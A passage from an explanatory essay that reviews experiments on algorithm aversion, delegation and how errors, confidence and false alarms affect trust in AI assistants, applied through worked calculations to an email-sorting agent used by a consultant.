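The most important difference may be that the forecasts had a right answer that didn't depend on the forecaster, while the consultant's own wishes partly determine which messages matter to her. Lombrozo suggests that people may prefer human judgment because they think it draws on information a model lacks. That belief was mistaken in the admissions task, but it is often correct for one's own mail. For instance, the consultant may know that she plans to move out and doesn't need to renew her lease, though nothing in her inbox mentions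 it. If she keeps such judgments for herself because she makes them better, she isn't showing algorithm aversion. The term applies only to tasks the agent does better, perhaps spotting a deadline deep in a long thread. Even on those tasks she may trust herself too much, because sorting one's own mail feels easy, and in the second study an easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts.

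### Paying for the agent twice

A participant who distrusted the model had to reject it, but the consultant can leave her agent running and still read everything herself. She then pays for the subscription and deals with the false alarms without saving any reading time.

The running example shows how much time this wastes. Suppose a miss loses her ten minutes, reading a discarded message takes her ten seconds, and she catches every miss she reads.

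| Minutes per day | Reads no discarded mail | Reads half | Reads all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Checking | 0 | −9.2 | −18.4 |
| Cost of misses | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Cost of false alarms | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Net gain or loss | +13.5 | +5.8 | −1.9 |

She loses 15.4 minutes a day by reading everything instead of trusting the agent, which adds up to over an hour in a working week. She would be slightly better off with no agent, unless having the important messages at the top is worth two minutes a day to her.

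Reading everything is a mistake in this example only because she loses little time to each miss. If she lost four hours to each one, she would be right to read everything, and should turn off the filtering or use the agent only to put messages in order.

None of the forecasting studies observed double reading, so this failure is inferred from people's loss of confidence. It is likely because reading everything for a while is also the obvious way to test a new agent. In a two-week trial, the consultant would see about 4 misses and 53 false alarms, but she would have no similar list of messages she overlooked or answered late before she had the agent. Dietvorst's later work, as Chicago Booth describes it, suggests that she wouldn't think to make one, because people tend to ask whether an algorithm meets a target they have in mind when they should ask whether it would do better than they would.

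She could make the trial fairer by counting her own mistakes for two weeks before turning the agent on. Even if the agent clearly made fewer mistakes, that might not persuade her, since in the first study more than two-thirds of the people who saw the model beat them still bet on their own forecasts.

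## Recommending jokes, and whether people avoid algorithms by default

Jokes are a closer match for an inbox than business students' later success, because only the listener can say whether a joke is funny. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people with a computer at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, and looked at whether people were willing to rely on the computer. They picked jokes because the task gives people many advantages. A friend knows the listener and understands the joke, while the computer worked only from ratings.

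### Guessing what a friend will laugh at

In one of the experiments, both people in each pair rated twelve jokes and then swapped computers. Each person saw their partner's ratings of four jokes picked at random and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight (Valley News, 2016).

The recommender also worked from four ratings, but unlike the humans, it had ratings of the same jokes from 454 people. These showed how opinions of one joke go with opinions of another, so it could make predictions without any information about why a joke is funny. As an invented example, suppose a joke about a lawyer scores 50 out of 100 on average, and people who rate a certain pun 10 points above its average tend to rate the lawyer joke 4 points above its own. If the partner rated the pun 20 points above average, the recommender would predict 50 + 8 = 58 for the lawyer joke. The real system combined four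 ratings rather than using just one.

The recommender was better than strangers, friends and family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. People did fairly well, but the recommender also did better in several further contests involving thousands of people, according to Valley News. People were still reluctant to rely on it. Yeomans and colleagues traced part of this reluctance to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand, and concluded that people have to understand a recommender as well as find it accurate. The belief is open to doubt, since few people could say how a friend guesses what will make them laugh, although they do make guesses of that kind themselves.

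If people avoid algorithms because they don't understand them, explanations should help, and sometimes they do. In the surveys reported in *Do People Like Algorithms*, a brief account of the data an algorithm uses changed the preferences of a large share of respondents. But at least a third clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and kept that preference after reading brief information favouring the other. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes explanations that failed. In one experiment, people saw which keywords a program had used to classify film reviews, and they trusted it less when its logic looked odd to them. In another, explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. An attention agent would probably do better to give a reason its user might have given herself,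 such as "your landlord needs a signature by Friday", than to describe its calculations accurately.

The recommender's advantage in accuracy may not carry over to email. Hundreds of people had rated the same jokes, and hundreds may receive the same newsletter, but only the consultant receives her landlord's letter. An agent can learn how people treat landlords' letters in general, but that is weaker evidence of how she would treat hers. People's aversion to the recommender seems more likely to carry over, because it depended on how they thought recommendations were made and persisted even though the recommender was more accurate.

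### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

The joke experiments and the forecasting experiments of 2015 could give the impression that people avoid algorithms by default. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite in most of their six experiments. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The usual measure of how much they relied on the advice is

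weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates toward advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, whether they were estimating a number from a picture or forecasting song popularity or romantic attraction. Researchers whom the team asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

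The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker in two of the experiments. In one, people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between an algorithm and another adviser. In the other, professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both conditions apply to the owner of an inbox, because the agent's judgment competes with her own and she has years of practice sorting her mail.

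Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another proposed explanation for the conflicting results: Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while the research on aversion studied decisions made for oneself. That would also suggest people will be averse to attention agents, but it is a suggestion for future research, not a finding. A simpler difference is that the appreciation experiments tested advice rather than delegation. Someone who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.25 still relies mostly on their own judgment.

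Averages also hide how much people differ. When *In Praise of Computation* offered a choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings, people split about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many became more inclined to choose it, but many others did not.

### What kind of question "what matters to me today" is

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann proposed in 2019 that people's trust in algorithms depends on the task. According to Antoniou's summary of their work in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks, because they think algorithms lack the human abilities those tasks require, and trust them more as a task becomes more objective. Objective tasks, like buying stocks, can be measured and quantified. Subjective tasks rest on opinion or intuition, and Antoniou's example is recommending jokes.

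Sorting mail involves both facts and personal judgment. Whether the lease renewal must be signed on Friday is a fact, but whether the consultant should deal with it before answering an old friend depends on what she values. In Lucca's test, outsiders could judge an email's type but not whether its owner needed to reply. If Castelo and colleagues are right, people will more readily accept an agent that finds deadlines and invoices than one that decides which friend can wait.

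The joke experiments show that people's feeling that a task is subjective is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. But an inbox poses a second difficulty, which those experiments avoided because the partner stated how funny each joke was. An attention agent mostly has to infer importance from behaviour, as Priority Inbox did. Kleinberg et al. (2023), who include two of the joke researchers, call this an inversion problem. The designer's real goal depends on a mental state that nobody measures directly, so the algorithm has to work backwards to it from behaviour. Their example is a "smart pantry" whose maker wants its owner to enjoy it in the long term. If the owner eats every packet of crisps, a pantry that only predicts behaviour will order more, whether or not she is glad of it. Likewise, if the consultant opens emails about furniture sales within minutes and puts off the lease for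 a week, an agent that copies her behaviour will rank the sales above the lease.

People may be wary of such inferences even when the results are acceptable. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer offered people two algorithms that would choose between lotteries for them. One picked the lottery with the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff over many tries, and most people were willing to delegate to it from the start. The other tried to pick what each person would have chosen, judging by their earlier choices, while avoiding clearly bad options. Clearly fewer people delegated to that one, and those who did were more likely to abandon it after a round that paid nothing, which didn't happen with the first algorithm. Suraci and colleagues ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main reason for the difference.

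This result is awkward for companies that promise their agents will learn what matters to the user. It suggests that some people would rather give their mail to an agent that follows a stated rule, such as "show me anything with a deadline this week", than to one that has learned from their habits. However, lotteries can be judged by expected value, and email has no equally obvious standard of success. A rule that is easy to state may also miss most of what the user cares about.

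### Distrusting a machine and disliking it

Antoniou separates two reasons for preferring a human's work. A person may believe that humans do the task better, or may dislike using a machine even if its work is just as good. In the model, a person's aversion is

aversion = *w* × (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₐ) + (*c*ₐ − *c*ₕ)

where *μ*ₕ and *μ*ₐ are how able the person believes humans and algorithms to be, and *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ are how much the person dislikes using each. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the quality of the work is hard to see, because the person then has to fall back on beliefs about who did it.

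Suppose the consultant thinks a human assistant would score 80 out of 100 at sorting her mail and an agent 70, and her dislike of having a machine do it is worth 3 points. If she can barely tell how well the mail has been sorted, *w* might be 0.9, and her aversion is 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 points. If she can see the quality almost fully, *w* might be 0.1, and her aversion falls to 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4 points. The part of her aversion that shrinks as quality becomes clearer comes from her beliefs about ability, and the part that remains when quality is fully visible is dislike.

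To test this, Antoniou had 349 people in the United Kingdom judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct, paying them 50p each time they were right. Some people got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that called for judgment about policy or uncertain outcomes. Some believed the answers came from economists, some believed AI chatbots had written them, and a control group was told nothing about the source. The answers were identical across these three groups.

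Antoniou found no sign of aversion with either kind of question. For the mathematical ones, Antoniou could rule out a difference of 1.5 points or more between human and AI answers, on a scale from −5 (all five rejected) to +5 (all five accepted), but not a smaller bias. The judgment questions were also less subjective than deciding what matters in an inbox, since each had an answer that at least 70% of academic economists agreed on.

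The more important limit is that participants never had to give up a decision. They read each answer and judged for themselves whether it was right, so a wish to keep the decision could not have affected the result. The closest equivalent in email is a ranked list that the user reads to the end, and the experiment gives some reason to expect that people would not much resist one.

### Final say against better results

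Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, varied how much say people kept. In three experiments with about 210 people each, participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Either option might only make a recommendation, leaving the participant the final say, or might decide on its own. Either might also be expected to produce better or worse results. The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, which is more than these three samples add up to.

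In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, at an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest. In the third, they imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. People marked their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The averages for the two investment experiments were 3.75 and 4.09, neither reliably different from the midpoint of 4. The average for dating was 3.50, a slight preference for the human.

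The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences came from what the algorithm offered.

| Decision | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% | 1.4% |
| Real investment of £1 | 24.8% | 0.5% (could be chance) |
| Imagined date | 10.1% | 14.8% |

These figures don't give a fixed rate at which people trade control for results. Results may have counted for less in dating partly because the two levels differed less, since 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%, while a 21% return is seven times a 3% return. Control is safer to compare because it was worded the same way in both imagined settings. Having the final say moved people 0.5 points towards the algorithm in investing and 1.7 points in dating. In dating, this easily outweighed the slight preference for a human matchmaker. The average was 5.55 when the algorithm offered the final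 say and the human didn't.

Email includes matters of both kinds. Receipts and delivery notices are more like the investment, because people mainly want them handled correctly, while a message from a sister or an old friend is more like the date. The same person might let an agent archive receipts unseen but want the final say over everything from her family. The evidence for this is indirect, since no one in the dating experiment went on a date, and £1 is too little for most people to mind losing control of it.

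### Offered an AI or a person

In those experiments, people had to choose one of the two helpers. People's wish to decide for themselves is easier to see when they can also decline both.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, and separately measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants underused both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, and were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

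Their design exposes a weakness in many earlier studies, including most of the 2015 forecasting studies. Those studies let people choose only between their own judgment and an algorithm's, so someone who distrusts machines would make the same choice as someone who would refuse any help.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the same ordering in a setting where earlier research had led people to expect strong aversion to machines. Their 5,639 participants were given a choice between two donations, $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. They could decide themselves or delegate the decision, half of them to an AI and half to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Participants weren't told how the AI worked or, if they delegated, which donation resulted. In the conditions with real money,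 the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

| Share who delegated | Offered an AI | Offered a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study, mostly students | 17% | 7% |
| Second study, German and US samples | 28% | 18% |
| Second study, real donations only | 30% | 16% |
| Second study, hypothetical donations only | 26% | 21% |

In every comparison, more people delegated to the AI, but most people still made the decision themselves. Some may have done so because they found the choice easy, rather than because they were reluctant to delegate. In the second study, 17% of those who called the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who called it very difficult.

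In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that they did so because it would make a better decision, and 13 mentioned handing over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one expected a better decision and 12 mentioned responsibility. Yet people had no evidence that the AI was good at making the decision. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of them convinced themselves it was, because this made it easier to give up an uncomfortable choice. When participants could delegate a real donation to the AI, they rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5, against 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. Among people offered a human delegate, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if the ratings only reflected people's existing views of AI.

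An inbox also contains uncomfortable choices, such as whether to give a former colleague a reference, lend a cousin money or volunteer for a neighbour's charity. If the consultant's agent marks the cousin's message as low priority, she never has to refuse him, and she can tell herself that the agent judges these things well. She would then be most willing to delegate the choices where she has the least reason to think the agent knows better than she does. This goes well beyond what Hüholt and Szech tested, since their participants chose between strangers they would never meet.

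Serious consequences for the user could have the opposite effect. Spiwoks and co-authors found that people showed algorithm aversion more often when a decision had more serious consequences. Someone who is happy to let an agent ignore a charity appeal may still insist on reading anything that could be from a court.

### How much of the reluctance is about machines

Irlenbusch's survey rejects the idea that people avoid or favor algorithms by default. People rely on AI selectively, and the useful question is whether they rely on it when they should. Irlenbusch interprets Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's work as showing that people value control apart from any effect on performance, and adds that someone who will have to answer for the outcome may have good reason to keep it. The consultant is in that position because a client who gets no reply will blame her, not her software.

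People sometimes refuse to delegate because they trust their own judgment, rather than because they value control. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which managers kept hiring decisions from a more efficient algorithm because they overrated their own skill, and delegated more after feedback on their errors. In another experiment, time pressure made people less confident in their forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's. Neither feedback nor time pressure would give someone who simply wanted to decide a reason to delegate more. This suggests that people will delegate more to attention agents on their busiest days, whether or not the agents are any better on those days.

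None of these experiments gives a percentage for each motive, and Irlenbusch treats such studies as better at identifying causes than at measuring how large they are elsewhere. Still, most of the reluctance in these laboratories seems to be about handing a decision to anyone. If distrust of machines were the main reason people keep decisions to themselves, they should delegate more readily to a human, but they delegated less readily to humans in both sets of experiments that offered the choice. They might have been more willing to delegate to trusted friends or experienced assistants, which these experiments didn't offer.

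Distrust specific to machines appears in matters of personal taste, as with the jokes and, more weakly, the dates, and after people have watched the machine make mistakes. In the 2015 forecasting studies, seeing the model's mistakes put people off it even when the alternative was a stranger, so a wish to decide for themselves cannot fully explain their distrust. An attention agent deals with personal taste every day, and its users see its false alarms. They may therefore start out mainly wanting to decide for themselves and come to distrust the machine later.

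Evidence that the agent is accurate can reduce distrust, but it does little for someone who would rather choose for herself which friend to answer first. To find out which motive applies to her, the consultant could imagine a human assistant with the same record of errors and ask whether she would let that person archive her mail before she has seen it. If she wouldn't, a better agent is unlikely to change her mind.

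## Which mistakes cost an assistant its user's trust

Two attention agents could make the same number of mistakes and lose very different amounts of their users' trust. In the forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors, but those errors differed mainly in size. Other researchers have varied the kind of mistake by changing whether the system failed on easy or hard items, whether it sounded confident when it was wrong, and whether it raised false alarms or missed things. Most of this work used targets, alarms or quiz questions, but one experiment used email.

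### Mistakes on easy items

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave people a computer aid for spotting targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed easy targets for one group and hard targets for another. The group whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on the hard targets, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy items did about as much damage as easy misses.

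People often judge each other's ability at hard tasks by their mistakes on easy ones, usually with good reason. A bookkeeper who can't add up a receipt will probably get the tax return wrong too. But different tasks may be hard for a machine. An agent might find the signing date in a forty-page lease and then put a furniture sale at the top of the inbox. The inbox mistake is poor evidence of how well the agent reads leases.

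*Learning From the Slips of Others* attributes the effect to how noticeable the error is, since it is hard to overlook a machine failing at something one could easily do oneself. It also describes a first-failure effect, in which the first mistake a person sees strongly influences how they treat the system afterwards. Expectations add to this. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people tend to expect automated aids to be flawless and to underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is.

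These findings suggest that an attention agent will quickly lose trust over false alarms. The consultant can tell in a second that a furniture sale doesn't matter, so flagging one looks like a basic mistake to her. After a few such mistakes, she may start to doubt the agent's reading of contracts and long threads, where it could be better than she is. The prediction is less certain for messages whose importance depends on her own wishes. If the agent repeatedly ranks an old friend below a supplier, she may be right to conclude that it doesn't understand what she cares about.

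### Explaining the mistake

Explaining why an assistant might make mistakes can limit the loss of trust. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

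In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised people's trust in a decision aid but didn't change their decisions. People who received the explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for people who didn't, but the two groups accepted the aid's recommendations almost equally often, 88% and 86% of the time. The aid was right 87% of the time. When it was wrong, people still agreed with it in 71% of cases, with or without an explanation. The results of the two experiments may differ because Dzindolet and colleagues explained why the aid could fail, while the later explanation was meant to make the aid more transparent.

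Email agents can offer both kinds of explanation. Gmail's short reasons for marking a message as important are of the second kind. A warning that the agent often misjudges first-time senders would be of the first kind, and more useful, because the user would know which decisions to check. The soldier studies also suggest that a plausible excuse for a mistake could restore the user's trust in an agent that goes on making it.

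### Five confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. They showed each participant 60 questions with answers from a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants saw the AI's confidence in each answer, decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the AI had answered correctly.

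For a control group, the AI's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right throughout. It was right about 70% of the time, with a stated confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. A second group saw ten questions of this kind, then five on which the AI was wrong but 70–100% confident, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and got 78% of their decisions about the AI's answers right, compared with 89%.

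A third group saw five correct answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their trust, as measured by their bets, fell less than that of the group that saw confident errors. But they earned almost as little afterwards, 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for the control group.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Total earned after the errors |
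|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after a single error could be due to chance, but three errors reliably lowered them. Beyond five errors, bets stopped falling while earnings kept dropping. People later got better at judging the AI. Those who had seen nine errors made the right decision 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% of the time after it. Their bets hardly rose, however, so they had not become much more willing to act on the AI.

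Bets measure trust imperfectly here because participants could also bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet shows that they were unsure how to interpret the system, which is different from thinking it inaccurate.

An attention agent expresses confidence whenever it labels a message "urgent" or puts it first. If the findings from the betting game apply here, marking a furniture sale "urgent" will reduce the user's trust more than marking it "possibly important", although both take the same few seconds to dismiss. But if the agent marked everything "possibly important", the user would have to work out for herself which messages to open first.

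### Why trust is slow to return

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and varied how long people used the aid before it failed. The aid's failures affected people's trust more than its correct recommendations did.

Some of this imbalance is rational. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's changing beliefs about an AI with a standard rule for learning from experience:

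change in belief = (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI has just been right and 0 if it has been wrong, and *m* is the chance of a correct answer that the person expected beforehand. *n* measures how firmly the person held the initial belief, as a number of imaginary past cases, and *t* counts the real cases so far, including this one.

Suppose the consultant believes that her agent is right 90% of the time, and *n* + *t* is 20. One error should lower her belief by 0.9 / 20, or 4.5 points, while a correct judgment would have raised it by only 0.1 / 20, or half a point. After the error, she needs nine correct judgments in a row to get back to 90%. If she had started at 95%, she would have needed 19. Even if she reasons perfectly, the more she trusts the agent, the more correct judgments it takes to make up for one mistake.

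Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes, so ordinary errors affected them less than they should have. The betting game showed a sharp drop despite this, but its errors came in a cluster and with misleading confidence. The arithmetic can't fully explain the slow recovery there either, because people who had seen five confident errors bet no more after 25 ordinary questions than they had before.

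One bad result may also lead people to ignore good advice from an AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally grew as people watched an AI perform well. But when they trusted a prediction that turned out to be worse than their own, they trusted the AI less on the next one and made larger errors. These analyses were exploratory.

Trust may recover even more slowly with email, because the user sees few of the agent's successes. In the running example, about 95% of the agent's correct decisions are to discard an email, and these can't restore her trust unless she looks through the rejected mail.

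### When one agent has several jobs

The same agent may sort mail, manage a calendar and choose news stories, so a mistake in one job could make its user doubt it in another. Biswas and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected data. They recruited 240 American adults, who each did ten rounds of each of three tasks, in random order. The same simulated assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar mistakes, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

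In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. This is closer to delegation than the setup in many other experiments, where people receive advice. Participants then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone finished a task thinking the AI was 10 points more accurate, they expected it to be 3 points more accurate at the start of the next one. In a simpler analysis, the figure was 4.3 points. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task seemed to affect their expectations only through the impression it had left.

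A person who knows little about an AI can reasonably take its poor grammar as weak evidence about its other abilities. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Within an inbox, the evidence may be strong, because an agent that overlooks the date in a landlord's letter could easily overlook the date in a tax notice.

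The effect on delegation was indirect. People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. With both measured together, the odds of delegating rose by about 21% with a 10-point increase in the AI's perceived accuracy and fell by about 14% with a 10-point increase in self-confidence.

These figures suggest that a failure at one task makes people delegate less of other tasks too, but the drop is smaller. Suppose the consultant would normally let the agent make half of her scheduling decisions and half of her decisions about sorting mail. If it muddles her calendar so badly that she thinks it 30 points less accurate at scheduling, she lets it make only about 36% of her scheduling decisions. She also starts out thinking it 9 points less accurate at sorting mail, which lowers the share of those decisions she delegates to about 46%.

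This estimate combines averages from short tasks in which people saw the right answer every time. A user who rarely learns whether the agent sorted her mail well has less evidence to correct an impression formed elsewhere, so the calendar failure could affect her trust for longer. But Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors on one type of question lowered trust for that type, which suggests that people can limit their distrust to the problem area when they can identify it. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing how reliable a system is at each task. An attention agent could show separate records for deadlines, new senders and calendar changes.

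### The assistant that looked for meeting requests

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) ran the experiment closest to an attention agent's work, reported in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* They built a copy of Outlook's web inbox with a Scheduling Assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to type in the date and time.

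Participants in the study preferred an assistant that mostly avoided misses to one that mostly avoided false alarms. The researchers had expected the opposite, as designers of such systems generally did. Each participant dealt with 20 emails from the published mail of the energy company Enron, and both versions of the assistant were right about ten and wrong about ten. The results cover 325 participants, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check.

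| | Version that avoided misses | Version that avoided false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct highlights | 5 | 5 |
| Correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| Accuracy as users rated it | 70.9% | 57.5% |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The measure of acceptance combined answers about whether people would use the assistant, recommend it and find it helpful, productive or annoying. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred the version with more false alarms because false alarms were easier to deal with than misses. Users could ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss they had to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand.

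Two details weaken the comparison. Counting correct highlights plus misses, 7 of the 20 emails contained a meeting request in the popular version and 13 in the less popular one. People with the less popular version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, which may explain some of their dissatisfaction. The accuracy question also used a scale from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting". That wording draws attention to recall, on which the popular version was far better.

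The researchers also tested three ways of preparing people for an imperfect assistant. One was a dial with a label saying the assistant was 50% accurate. Another was a set of example sentences with the assistant's verdicts, including a likely mistake. The third was a slider that let people choose between fewer detections, which would miss some requests, and more detections, which would include some false suggestions.

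In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, the accuracy label, the examples and the slider each did roughly what the researchers intended. People who read on the label that the assistant was right half the time still expected 68% accuracy, compared with 79% without the label. The examples raised people's sense of understanding from 5.44 to 5.90 out of 7. The slider raised their sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62, while the label slightly reduced it.

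In the main experiment, preparation helped only with the version people had liked less. Their acceptance of that version after use was 4.56 without preparation and 5.23 with one of the three methods. The slider seemed to help most, cutting the average fall in acceptance from 0.81 points to 0.17. The label cut it to 0.29, though that result could more easily be due to chance, and the examples had no reliable effect. The groups were small, with 18 people for the slider and 16 for the label, and the methods didn't differ reliably from one another.

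The slider's success is odd because moving it apparently didn't change the errors people saw, since the researchers had assigned each person to a version in advance. The feeling of control may have been enough. Preparation made people more willing to accept the assistant, but it didn't make them faster or more accurate at handling the emails.

The experiment supports having an attention agent err towards flagging too much, provided it leaves all the mail in view. It also suggests that a short warning about errors could prevent some disappointment, particularly if the agent is worse than its user expects. But participants spent only about ten minutes with someone else's email, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to eight false highlights in every twenty messages over a month.

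### When alarms go off too often

Research on alarms suggests that false alarms do more harm than misses. In a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated warning aid. An aid that raised many false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one that missed many problems. False alarms made students less ready to respond when an alarm sounded and to assume that all was well when the aid stayed silent. Misses appeared to affect only how students responded to the aid's silence.

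Other experiments agree in part. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) found that false alarms hurt people's performance more than misses did, though the effect on reported trust was weaker. In a mine-detection task, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people whose aid had a high false-alarm rate performed worse than people with no aid. It recommends telling users how many false alarms to expect so that they rely on the aid more appropriately.

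People don't always abandon a poor aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that false alerts are easy to notice and may lower trust, but that people who find a task difficult may depend on an aid even when they would do better alone. A user with hundreds of unread messages might keep relying on a bad agent for the same reason.

When the meeting assistant highlights a sentence by mistake, the user can ignore it in a moment, and she was going to read the email anyway, whereas a false alarm pulls someone away from another task. The assistant's misses are also easier to discover. The email participants opened each message and could see that the assistant had overlooked a request, but someone busy with another task may notice a missed warning only by checking the system herself. The last two rows of the table apply this explanation to attention agents.

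| Setting | Cost of dismissing a false alarm | Does the user see a miss? | More damaging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted meeting requests | A moment's attention | Yes, while reading the email | Misses |
| Alarms during another task | An interruption | Only if she checks | False alarms |
| Ranked list, read to the end | A few seconds | Yes, further down the list | Misses (predicted) |
| Phone alerts, other mail archived | An interruption | Late or never | False alarms for trust, misses for harm (predicted) |

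An agent that sends too many alerts can cause the misses it was meant to prevent. In the running example, catching the last 0.3 important messages a day added twenty false alarms a day. If each flagged message triggers an alert, the consultant gets 29.8 a day, and only 6 of them matter. Precision falls from 60% to 20%. Suppose she used to read every alert but now ignores one in ten. She then misses 0.6 important messages a day, twice as many as before. The new setting reduces her misses only if she ignores fewer than one alert in twenty.

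A user who ignores her assistant's alerts trusts it too little if they are still worth reading. With a precision of 20%, she reads five alerts to find one important message. At half a minute each, that takes 2.5 minutes, so she should keep reading if missing the message would lose her ten. But after weeks of alerts about furniture sales, she may have learned to ignore them. If she can recognise important alerts from the sender's name, she will miss fewer messages than this calculation suggests, but she will be doing part of the agent's job.

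### Obvious misrankings and hidden misses

Together, these experiments suggest that users will judge an attention agent mainly by mistakes that do them little harm. When an email about a furniture sale appears at the top of the inbox, the user sees it at once, easily recognises it as a mistake, and thinks the agent was confident in it, but it wastes only a few seconds. If the agent archives the client's message, the consultant may lose an afternoon's work, but her trust won't fall until she finds out.

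A change that makes an agent worse could therefore make it more popular. Suppose its designer raises the threshold for flagging a message, so that false alarms fall from 3.8 to 0.8 a day and misses rise from 0.3 to 1.3. The calculation below uses the earlier assumptions, with ten minutes lost per miss.

| Per day | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, which she sees | 3.8 | 0.8 |
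| Misses, mostly hidden | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Precision | 60% | 85% |
| Recall | 95% | 78% |
| Net gain in minutes | 13.5 | 5.7 |

She sees that the agent's flags are now right 85% of the time instead of 60%, so she will probably trust it more, even though it saves her less than half as much time as before. If she lost twenty minutes to each miss, the new setting would leave her worse off than having no agent.

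Ordinary feedback could push an agent in this direction without anyone intending it, because users can dismiss an alert about a furniture sale but can't complain about a message they never saw. Priority Inbox also learned from users' corrections, but users could still find the important mail it missed further down the page. If a system archives that mail instead, users will mostly correct false alarms, and the system will learn to flag less.

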